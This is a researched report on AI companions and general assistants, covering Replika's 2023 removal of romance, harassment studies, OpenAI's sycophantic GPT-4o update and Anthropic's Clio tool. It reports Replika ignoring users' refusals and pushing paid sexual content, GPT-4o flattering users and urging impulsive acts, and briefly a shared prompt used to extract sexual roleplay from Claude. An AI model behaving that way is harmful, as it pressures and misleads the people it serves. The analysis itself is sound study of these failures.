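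In late 2022 Luka also ran advertisements on social media that offered "NSFW pics" (not suitable for work) and "hot roleplay". A spokesperson told PC Gamer that one advertisement about romance had run for less than two weeks. The magazine's writer, who had seen several of the advertisements, thought this statement played down their number and reach.

Kuyda told Tong that users were never meant to get so involved, and that "We never promised any adult content." She said the company had briefly advertised "hot selfies", but she did not consider them sexual because the Replikas were not fully naked. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said that sexting was part of the business model, and that Luka emphasised it after realising it could bring in subscriptions. Rodichev now runs a rival chatbot company, so he is not neutral, but Luka's advertisements and subscription options support his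 account.

Kuyda may well not have intended or foreseen romance in 2017, but by 2022 Luka could hardly have called it unexpected. People who paid for a partner had picked "partner" from a menu, so Luka didn't have to read anyone's messages to know what they wanted. Another company, Iconiq, said that a quarter of the more than a billion messages to its chatbot Kuki had been sexual or romantic, although it had designed Kuki to deflect such messages. Luka may instead have failed to foresee how users would react when it took the romance away.

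### Users who insulted their Replikas

Some users insulted their Replikas and posted the results online. These posts show that the abuse happened but not how common it was, since people who want an audience may provoke or invent the worst exchanges. Others kept the abuse private, like the married AI Dungeon player who had liked being able to threaten his Replika. A researcher reading forums would have missed his threats, which Luka could have found in its stored messages.

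Users who insult their Replikas probably have motives as varied as those of the children who hit robots in shopping malls. A user might be curious about the reply, angry with someone else, or acting out a scene, and Luka could not tell which from the insult alone. Luka also had less reason to intervene than a robot's owner does, because an insult doesn't damage a chatbot and no bystander sees it.

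In a letter to Italy's data protection authority in May 2023, Luka said it handled such messages with filters that looked for words and patterns associated with self-harm, insults and murder. The chatbot then changed the subject or offered self-help resources. Hello Barbie's writers had also planned for the doll to ignore insults. Changing the subject is sensible when a user is trying to provoke a reaction, and no one has to report or ban him, but it is a poor response if he means to hurt a real person and the filter can't detect that he is no longer talking about the chatbot.

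Abuse could also affect other users if Luka trained its models on it. Luka told the authority that it improved its model using short extracts from conversations and users' reactions to particular messages, such as "love", "funny" or "offensive". It said it removed names and other identifying details first. If a user marked a cruel exchange as funny, the model might learn to produce similar messages for users who would not find them funny.

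### A chatbot that wouldn't take no for an answer

Other users complained that Replika was mistreating them. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of the app from Google's app store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped reviews that were very short or longer than 68 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then used software to select those with a negative tone, which left 35,105.

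Next, the researchers gave an OpenAI model a definition of online sexual harassment and used the model to find reviews that complained of such harassment. It flagged 1,040. The researchers read these, discarded 240 as false positives and analysed the remaining 800.

The most common specific complaint, in 177 reviews, was that Replika persisted after a user had objected, in some cases repeatedly, by telling it no or to stop. In 106 reviews, users complained that Replika sent them photographs unasked or demanded photographs from them. Another 85 described safety measures that did not work. One user had set Replika to be a brother so that it wouldn't flirt, but it flirted anyway. In 21 reviews, the writer claimed to be a minor. The researchers found 317 reviews too brief to tell what had happened.

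A further 93 reviews described what the researchers called a "seductive marketing scheme", in which Replika started a sexual conversation or sent a blurred picture, then prompted the user to pay to continue. The AI model may have generated some of the flirting by itself, but Luka must have built the blurred-picture feature and the payment request.

Luka's reliance on feedback may partly explain the rest. According to Kuyda, by August 2021 Replika ran on a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, that Luka had trained further on users' feedback. People who enjoyed flirting presumably rewarded it, and the model could then have flirted with people who didn't enjoy it. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, and warn that training on their feedback could produce a chatbot that suits other people badly.

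The 800 reviews do not show how many users Replika harassed. They make up 2.3% of the negative reviews but only about 0.8% of all reviews of suitable length, and most users never write a review. The researchers excluded long reviews to save money, so they may have lost some of the most detailed accounts. They checked every review the model selected but not the 34,000 or so it rejected, so they probably missed some complaints. They also could not check a reviewer's account against the conversation, which only Luka and the user had.

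Reviewers had complained of sexual behaviour by Replikas since 2017. The share of reviews with such complaints rose after Replikas became able to send selfies in September 2022, and peaked at almost 3% in December 2022, when male Replikas began sending erotic ones. (The paper gives the peak as December 2023, but its data end before then.) The share fell significantly after Luka restricted sexual content in February 2023. Luka therefore had public evidence of the problem for years, and evidence within weeks of introducing selfies that they were making it worse.

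### February 2023

In January 2023, Vice reported on Replika's unwanted advances. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading press reports and making its own checks. On 2 February it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) recounts its finding that Replika asked new users only for a name, an e-mail address and their gender, and did not block users who made clear that they were minors. Luka blocked all access from Italy. It maintained that its mobile app had already had an age gate, a screen that asks for a date of birth.

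At about the same time, users everywhere noticed their Replikas were refusing sex. When they suggested it, the chatbot gave replies such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Luka hadn't announced the change. Some users said ordinary conversation had also got worse, and a spokesperson admitted the new filters had caused several bugs. Free users, who had never had access to erotic roleplay, reported that their Replikas' personalities had changed too.

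Butterworth told Tong that Lily Rose was "a shell of her former self", and that he didn't know how to tell anyone around him that he was grieving. Andrew McCarroll, who had started using the app with his wife's blessing while she was ill, said it felt as if the company had lobotomised his Replika. Moderators on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. Many users demanded refunds or gave the app one star.

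Luka at first insisted that it would not reverse the change. On 24 March, it let users go back to the old version of their Replika, including erotic roleplay, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. Kuyda said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

### Why Luka made the change

Luka's reasons for removing romance are still unclear. Kuyda said that it had nothing to do with Italy or investors, and that she had felt a need to set safety and ethical standards. She told Vice that it was hard to make the unfiltered AI models safe for everyone. De Freitas et al. and Namvarpour et al. describe the removal as a response to the Italian order.

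The order applied only to people in Italy, so it did not require Luka to change anything for Americans. But when Luka asked the Garante on 31 March to lift the order, it said that one of the steps it had taken was to limit sexual conversations to existing users. That suggests the restriction was connected to the order, although Luka had good reason to present its earlier decisions as concessions.

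Luka chose 1 February, the day before the order, as the cut-off date. This fits Kuyda's account, but Luka might have picked the date only because it was the first of the month. January's press reports may also have prompted both the regulator and the company to act. Tong reports that many venture capital firms avoid businesses that involve pornography, and that two investors on Replika's board did not reply to her questions. Without Luka's internal messages from January, nobody outside the company can tell which of these pressures mattered most.

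### What users wrote before and after

De Freitas and colleagues used the removal as a natural experiment. They downloaded all 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. Software then classified each post as positive, negative or neutral and identified the emotion it expressed.

Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before 3 February, and about 141 negative and 60 positive ones afterwards. They posted four times as much overall, but the share of negative posts also rose, from about a quarter to more than a third. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after Luka introduced a different feature in June 2023.

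They also searched for phrases connected with poor mental health, such as "I want to die". The number of posts containing one rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Some users were certainly distressed, but far more wrote about refunds. The number of posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321.

The researchers checked the software by reading some of the posts. Of 100 posts it had classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected it to changes in Replika, and 40 described the complete loss of a companion. The software was even less reliable at recognising happiness. Posts it classified as joyful increased after the removal, but many were jokes, irony, happy memories or tips for getting round the filter. Luka would have made similar mistakes if it had measured its users' reactions with classifiers alone.

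### Measuring mourning

De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 Replika users, recruited from Reddit, to rate eight relationships for closeness, satisfaction and whether they could count on the other party when things went wrong. On all three measures, Replika scored above a close friend and below a close family member.

In a second survey, 120 users imagined that seven things would cease to exist, including their Replika, their pet and their favourite brand. They rated how much they would mourn each one and whether life would have less meaning without it. Mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a brand. Replika scored no higher than a favourite app on a separate measure of disappointment (both about 75). Participants seem to have distinguished losing a useful product from losing something like a companion.

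De Freitas and colleagues thought users grieved because they felt the original Replika was gone, even though the app still had the same name and face. They call this identity discontinuity. Earlier research had found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by their moral character and personality. Families can feel that a relative with dementia is no longer the same person, for example. If users judge chatbots in the same way, a Replika that suddenly turned cold could seem like a different one.

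They tested this in an experiment with 320 users of various AI companions. Each participant imagined an update after which their companion either stayed the same or turned cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half also read that they could return to the old version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, how far the companion had lost its identity, and how much less they would value the app.

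| Imagined update | Average mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, with the option to go back | 39 |

Participants mourned much more when their companion turned cold. The option to go back reduced that mourning by about a quarter, but participants who had it still mourned far more than those whose companion had not changed. When the companion had not changed, the option slightly increased mourning, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference.

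In another experiment, 302 users imagined changes to their companion. Mourning averaged 14 for no change, 21 if the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 if it could also talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this last version was technically better, so an engineer could easily ship such an update without expecting anyone to grieve.

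Because the researchers assigned participants at random, the experiments are good evidence that the imagined changes caused the differences in mourning, but weaker evidence that a sense of lost identity was the reason. Participants rated their mourning and the change in the companion's identity at the same time, so people who were upset might have exaggerated the change. The researchers also departed from the statistical analysis they had registered in advance. They had expected the option to go back to comfort people who already felt that their companion was gone, but found that it made participants less likely to feel this in the first place.

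### Who answered the surveys

The average age of participants was 31 in the first survey of Replika users and 51 in the second, which Kuyda helped to advertise on Replika's official forums. In the first survey, 72% had a monthly subscription, whereas only about one in eight of all Replika users paid anything. Like the owners on doll and Aibo forums, these volunteers were probably keener than most users.

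Such samples show that some people feel closer to Replika than to their friends, but not how common this is. The headline finding that users feel closer to Replika than to their best friend therefore applies to these 101 volunteers, not to 2 million users. The survey also asked about "a close friend", not the best one. The experiments drew on a broader group, most of whom did not pay for their companion, but those participants were imagining a loss, and their ratings may differ from what they would feel if it happened.

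The Reddit posts are about a real loss, but the people posting may have changed along with the mood, because news of the removal could have brought in angry users who had never posted before. No one can calculate from 63 posts how many of Luka's 250,000 subscribers were in distress, since most people who are suffering don't post about it on Reddit.

The research also left users with less privacy. Researchers studied people who had gone to a forum to grieve together, and the moderators of the main Replika forums eventually stopped researchers from posting new studies. The Drexel team reworded the reviews it quoted so that readers could not find the originals by searching.

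### The Italian fine and Replika in 2026

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met conditions including an age gate on every registration page, a clearer privacy policy, and a way for users to report inappropriate replies. Luka also promised that a relaunched Italian version would offer romance but not sex.

In May 2025, Garante privacy announced in a press release, *AI*, that it had fined Luka €5 million. The authority concluded that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for the different ways it used people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no way to verify users' ages. It found that Luka's newer age checks were still deficient, and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model. An appeal against the fine is pending.

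Luka argued to the Garante that users who volunteered sensitive information in a chat had thereby given explicit consent to its use. This is hard to accept because Luka advertised Replika as a caring companion, and someone who tells a partner about an illness or a sexual fantasy is not thinking about what a company may do with the text.

The fine did not help the users who had grieved, because data protection law covers how a company handles information and whether children are safe, not how it withdraws a companion. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that regulators should make companies explain how they will prevent harm to users who become attached. They point out that companion apps in the United States counted as "general wellness" products and escaped most regulation.

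Luka still sells Replika as a companion that is "Always on your side", and claims more than 42 million registered users (Ellerton, *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, 2026). That figure includes people who signed up once and never came back, so it doesn't measure current use. The company says it has limited explicit romantic content and added warnings about emotional dependence, but forum comments suggest that users still fall in love (Desde Abajo, *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado*, 2026). In December 2026 the cheapest subscription cost $79.99 a year, according to the price guide *Replika AI Companion*, which took the figure from a page on Luka's website with the address "ai-girlfriend".

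### How to take a feature away

Removing sexual messages protected users who had never wanted them but hurt others who had paid for them. The complaints and the risk to children gave Luka good reason to act, but it could have spared its users some of the distress, most simply by telling them what it was doing.

When Lily Rose said that she wanted to do something they were both comfortable with, Butterworth took this as rejection by his partner. A message from Luka could have explained that the company had changed the software, what users could still do, and how to get a refund. With notice, users could also have saved old conversations or said goodbye. Many would still have grieved, but fewer might have thought that their Replika had stopped loving them.

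Luka could have given adults several weeks' notice without leaving children exposed in the meantime. It could have stopped sexual content immediately for new users and anyone whose age was in doubt, stopped the unwanted advances for everyone, and warned established adult users before making any further change. By late March, after seven weeks of distress among users, it had arrived at something similar.

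A gradual change could help if it reaches a few users first, but it could hurt if each Replika changes slowly. If a Replika became slightly less affectionate every week, its user might feel that a partner was losing interest. Butterworth sometimes saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again, and this seems to have made things harder for him. It would probably be kinder to make the whole change at once for a small group who had agreed to try it, ask them about it, and then decide whether to extend it to everyone else.

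Companies could also keep old versions available, as De Freitas and colleagues recommend. This would help most when a company replaces a model with a better one, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT users who had grown attached to it. It would help less when the old version is dangerous, but even then an operator could restore the companion's manner and memories without everything it used to do. De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether advance notice reduces mourning, but Luka could find out by asking its users before the next big update.

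## ChatGPT and Claude: measuring companionship in general-purpose assistants

Luka sold Replika as a companion, so it knew what its customers were paying for. OpenAI and Anthropic sold ChatGPT and Claude mainly as help with work, study and everyday questions. To learn how many people also used them as a friend or confidant, each company had to search millions of conversations, most of them about other things.

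### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update caused the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault in that personality could affect many people at once.

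OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes replies, software scores them on several measures, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery. Luka may have taught Replika to flirt in much the same way.

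Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the figures over the testers, but none of the tests measured flattery. Users' approval was poor evidence here, because people may well enjoy being flattered.

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". It said it had not seen this as much a year earlier and that it "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. OpenAI had already studied emotional use, however. In November 2024 it asked users whether they considered ChatGPT a friend, and in March 2025 its researchers and colleagues at MIT published a trial of ChatGPT's effects on loneliness. OpenAI admitted in the same post that its research on emotional reliance had not yet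 become part of its pre-release checks. It has since added tests for flattery and promised to block releases over personality problems even when the figures look good.

### How Clio summarises conversations nobody reads

Anthropic built a tool called Clio that uses aggregate analysis to discover uses nobody had thought to build a classifier for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Suppose a widower in a small town tells Claude about his day every evening and mentions his late wife by name.

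First, a Claude model reads each conversation and answers a preset question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. For the widower's conversation, it might write "seeks company in the evenings after a bereavement". Clio can also record simple features such as the number of messages or the language.

Next, Clio turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It groups these lists using a standard method called k-means. It picks several centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The widower's answer would probably end up near those of other bereaved or lonely people, even though nobody had specified such a group in advance.

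Clio then discards any group that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations. If the widower were the only person using Claude in this way, his conversations would not appear in the results. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. Another model then removes any summaries that could identify a person or a small organisation. Staff see only the remaining summaries, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones, with the size of each group.

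The process costs an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier. The researchers also checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries.

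Clio's minimum group sizes protect users, but they also hide anything rare. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. In one such run, they found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt to get sexual roleplay out of Claude, and banned them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that employees get no access to raw conversations, but it describes Clio as a research tool, and a user's privacy depends on Anthropic's choice of settings as well as on the method.

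Anthropic also used Clio to check its other classifiers. They had wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, a kind of mistake familiar to AI Dungeon's players. But the classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about "unconstrained" roleplay on sensitive themes, many of which Anthropic probably wanted them to catch.

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups put their own questions to it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that badly worded questions produce misleading groupings, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if researchers ask what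 went wrong and don't allow an answer such as "nothing". Anyone measuring dependence on chatbots could easily make this mistake.

The privacy protections are not perfect either. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the artificial conversations it targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers such an attack on the real system far too difficult to be worthwhile.

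### What Anthropic found in Claude's conversations

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid individual accounts. Researchers removed requests to write stories and other content, then kept the conversations that software classified as personal exchanges driven by an emotional or psychological need. They also removed any roleplay in which the user had sent fewer than four messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original set.

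Most of these conversations were about relationships with other people or involved coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage sexual roleplay, so these figures are weak evidence of what people would do if it didn't. People who sought companionship often wrote about persistent loneliness or existential dread. Some long conversations began as counselling or coaching and turned into companionship, so a count based on users' opening requests would have missed them.

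Claude refused or challenged something in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, for instance when users wanted dangerous advice about losing weight. Users also sounded slightly more positive in their last three messages than in their first three. Anthropic found this reassuring but admitted that people may state a problem first and discuss it more calmly later. The comparison covered only conversations with at least six user messages, so it left out people who quit early because of bad replies.

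The study counted conversations rather than people, which is its main weakness as a measure of companionship. Anthropic did not follow individual users and says this made emotional dependence difficult to study. The study also excluded fiction, so it may have missed people whose friendship with Claude takes the form of a shared story. The researchers who checked the categories by hand had trouble telling some apart.

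University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports that a later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations found that about 6% sought personal advice. That is about double the earlier figure for emotional use, but the two aren't directly comparable because the later one includes advice on health, careers and money. Only 12% of the advice concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of all the conversations.

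### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT's logs

OpenAI did follow individual users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the company and the MIT Media Lab used 25 classifiers they had built to detect signs of emotion. An AI model first judged whether a conversation suggested loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. If so, it looked for more specific signs, such as a user expressing affection or ChatGPT calling the user "honey". The classifiers made about 36 million judgments on more than 3 million conversations. No person read the conversations, and the study kept only the labels, linked to an internal number for each user.

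The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they added that day's 1,000 heaviest users to a group they continued to follow, and they compared this group with a random sample of the feature's users. The classifiers flagged the heavy users' conversations more often, in some cases more than twice as often. But among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most were rarely or never flagged by most of the classifiers. Within the top tenth, a few were flagged in over half of their conversations, which an average for the whole group would have hidden.

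The researchers also received 4,076 answers to a short survey on ChatGPT's website. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. About 400 survey respondents had enough English conversations to analyse, and those who called ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often. This is evidence that the classifiers were detecting something real, which is useful because OpenAI had otherwise checked them against only a small set of examples. However, people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

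The survey also asked how users felt about changes to the model, such as a new voice or personality. Both groups appeared sensitive to such changes, and heavy users slightly more so. OpenAI collected these answers nine months before it took GPT-4o away.

### The four-week trial

ChatGPT's logs could not show whether using it made people lonelier or lonely people used it more, so the two teams ran a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in full. The teams recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and received $100 at the end.

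The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of chat mode and topic. A third used text, a third a neutral voice, and a third a more emotionally expressive voice. Within each group, some received a personal topic every day, such as what they were most grateful for, others received an impersonal one, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

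By the end, participants were on average less lonely but also spent less time with other people. Both changes were very small, and the season or a holiday could have caused them, because nobody in the trial went without a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues later avoided this problem by having some ChatGPT users give up AI assistants.

In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This does not establish that longer use caused the changes, because the researchers did not assign some people to use ChatGPT for longer. Participants whose month was going badly may have turned to it more. The analysis accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but could not account for later events such as a break-up.

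Comparisons between the assigned groups are more reliable. Among people who spent the same time with ChatGPT, those using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text, though these advantages faded with heavier use. People given personal topics became a little lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. So a company could not assume that keeping conversations impersonal would prevent dependence.

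The trial also suggested that people looking for emotional conversation choose voice. In an earlier sample of almost 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the classifiers had been triggered between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers decided who would use voice, emotional signs were most common in text. If OpenAI had looked only at its logs, it might have concluded that voice made conversations more emotional.

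Nearly 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Participants spent an average of just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the study required, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. The trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for most of the evening, or about what happens after a year.

### How many people are in distress

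In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. The table gives the shares from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the number of people they imply. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) put weekly users at more than 800 million.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
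|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The calculation for the first row is 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000. One person may show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. Dataconomy described the first figure as "precisely 0.15 percent", but OpenAI called it an initial estimate that might change materially.

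The result depends heavily on what OpenAI chose to count. The first row covers people who wrote explicitly about planning or intending suicide, so it leaves out anyone who only hinted at it. OpenAI's separate count of messages also included hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan, and came to 0.05% of messages. That percentage is smaller despite the broader definition because even a user in danger sends many messages about other things.

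To measure emotional attachment, OpenAI looked for signs that users were attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. A contented user with plenty of friends who also considers ChatGPT a friend would not count. The 0.15% figure is an estimate of apparently harmful attachment, so it doesn't contradict the Gallup survey in which a third of young people said they had used AI as a companion. OpenAI's figure also covers only one week. If different people show these signs in different weeks, many more will show them over a year.

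Classifier errors can change such a small figure just as much. Suppose a classifier catches a share *s* of the users who are in danger and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. If the true share in danger is *p*, the classifier will flag a share *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all users, so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). In its post, OpenAI does not give *s* or *f*, or say whether it had already corrected for them. The next table uses *q* = 0.15% and *s* = 80%.

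| Other users wrongly flagged | True share in danger | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.13% | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | 500,000 |

In the last row, two-thirds of the people flagged would be false positives. Even an error rate of one user in a thousand is hard to achieve if the software checks every message. If it wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless messages, it would wrongly flag about one in a thousand of the users who sent 100 messages that week. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

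The true number could therefore be half or twice the published one. Even at half, hundreds of thousands of people a week would be writing to ChatGPT about ending their lives, which was reason enough for OpenAI to improve its replies. But OpenAI can't tell from an estimate which of them will act, and it would need far better evidence about an individual before referring that person to the police.

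OpenAI trained ChatGPT, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, to recognise distress better and to encourage contact with other people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he prefers talking to AI, and ChatGPT thanks him but says it is there to add to the good things people give him, not replace them. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of acceptable replies on OpenAI's hardest tests of emotional reliance rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version.

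OpenAI both defined a good reply and wrote the test, so a large improvement is unsurprising. Clinicians who compared replies on emotional reliance found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o. They also disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the replies they rated, which limits the precision of any such score.

### Taking GPT-4o away

OpenAI had already learned in August 2025 how attached some people were to GPT-4o. When it released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed the older model from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

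*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read all of them and found signs of attachment to GPT-4o as a companion in about 27%, and reliance on it for work or other practical tasks in 13%. Some posts showed both. One user called the loss "a huge blow to business", because GPT-4o had been a partner in creative work.

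Many users objected less to GPT-5 than to having no choice. Lai argues that the lack of choice turned private disappointment into a protest about users' rights. The statistical evidence for this comes from matching words in social media posts, and people who complain about losing a choice are quite likely to mention rights as well. The posts also came from only 381 accounts and were written for an audience. They are good evidence of why the protesters were angry, but not of how many ChatGPT users agreed.

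Japanese users shared the feeling. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared reactions in Japanese and English, quotes one who had "cried all morning" and wanted to be able to choose the earlier model. Replika's users had grieved in 2023 for much the same reason. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that the newer models were colder and, as its title indicates, rejected it.

OpenAI had reasons to move users off GPT-4o. Its *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 was less prone than GPT-4o to flattery and unhealthy emotional reliance, and gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. OpenAI thus faced a harder version of Luka's problem, because some users valued GPT-4o for a warmth that was difficult to separate from its faults. OpenAI brought the model back, but by October it was sending some sensitive conversations to models it considered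 safer.

OpenAI handled the second withdrawal more considerately. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days to prepare (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It added that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a friendly style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. These options may satisfy users who miss GPT-4o's tone, but they may not help those who think of it as a particular individual.

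OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that is a share of all users, it understates how many wanted the model, because most of them could not have chosen it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The small share also does not show how much each person would miss the model. OpenAI retired it on the announced date, although business and education customers could keep using it inside their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

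### When Claude ends a conversation

Anthropic has also given Claude a way to respond to abuse without staff reading the conversation. In August 2025 the company announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end a conversation in its chat app if a user was persistently abusive or kept making extremely harmful requests. Its examples included requests for sexual content involving children and for information that could help someone carry out mass violence.

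Anthropic's main stated reason was the possible welfare of the model. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but wanted to take precautions with little downside in case it did. In tests before the release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users persisted, and it tended to end such conversations when it could. This behavior can't establish that the model feels anything, because it learned to write from people who have feelings.

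Claude is supposed to end a conversation only when the user asks it to or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed. Anthropic told Claude not to end a conversation if the user might be about to hurt themselves or someone else. Without that exception, Claude could abandon a person whose insults were a sign of despair. The exception still depends on Claude recognising the danger, which is difficult when the person only sounds angry.

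The user can't add to the closed conversation, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Closing a conversation by mistake therefore does the user little harm. Being able to go back matters most to someone who has spent months on one conversation and thinks of it as a relationship. But a determined abuser can also carry on, so the measure protects Claude, if Claude needs protecting, only until the user opens another chat.

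## Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account that was not reported to police

A case involving ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, is the fullest public test of what an operator owes other people once it has seen something alarming. In June 2025, OpenAI staff reviewed a user's conversations because software had flagged the account for possible violence. The company banned the account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the same user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

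Luka and Latitude learned about many problems with their products from complaints. OpenAI's own system flagged this account eight months before the attack, so the dispute is mainly about what the company did next.

### What OpenAI saw and did

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, admitted the central facts in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI shut the account down for breaking its rules but did not report it to the police. O'Leary wrote that, from what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

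The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a discussion among about a dozen OpenAI employees. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. The public learned of the ban only after the shooting, when OpenAI confirmed it to reporters (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)).

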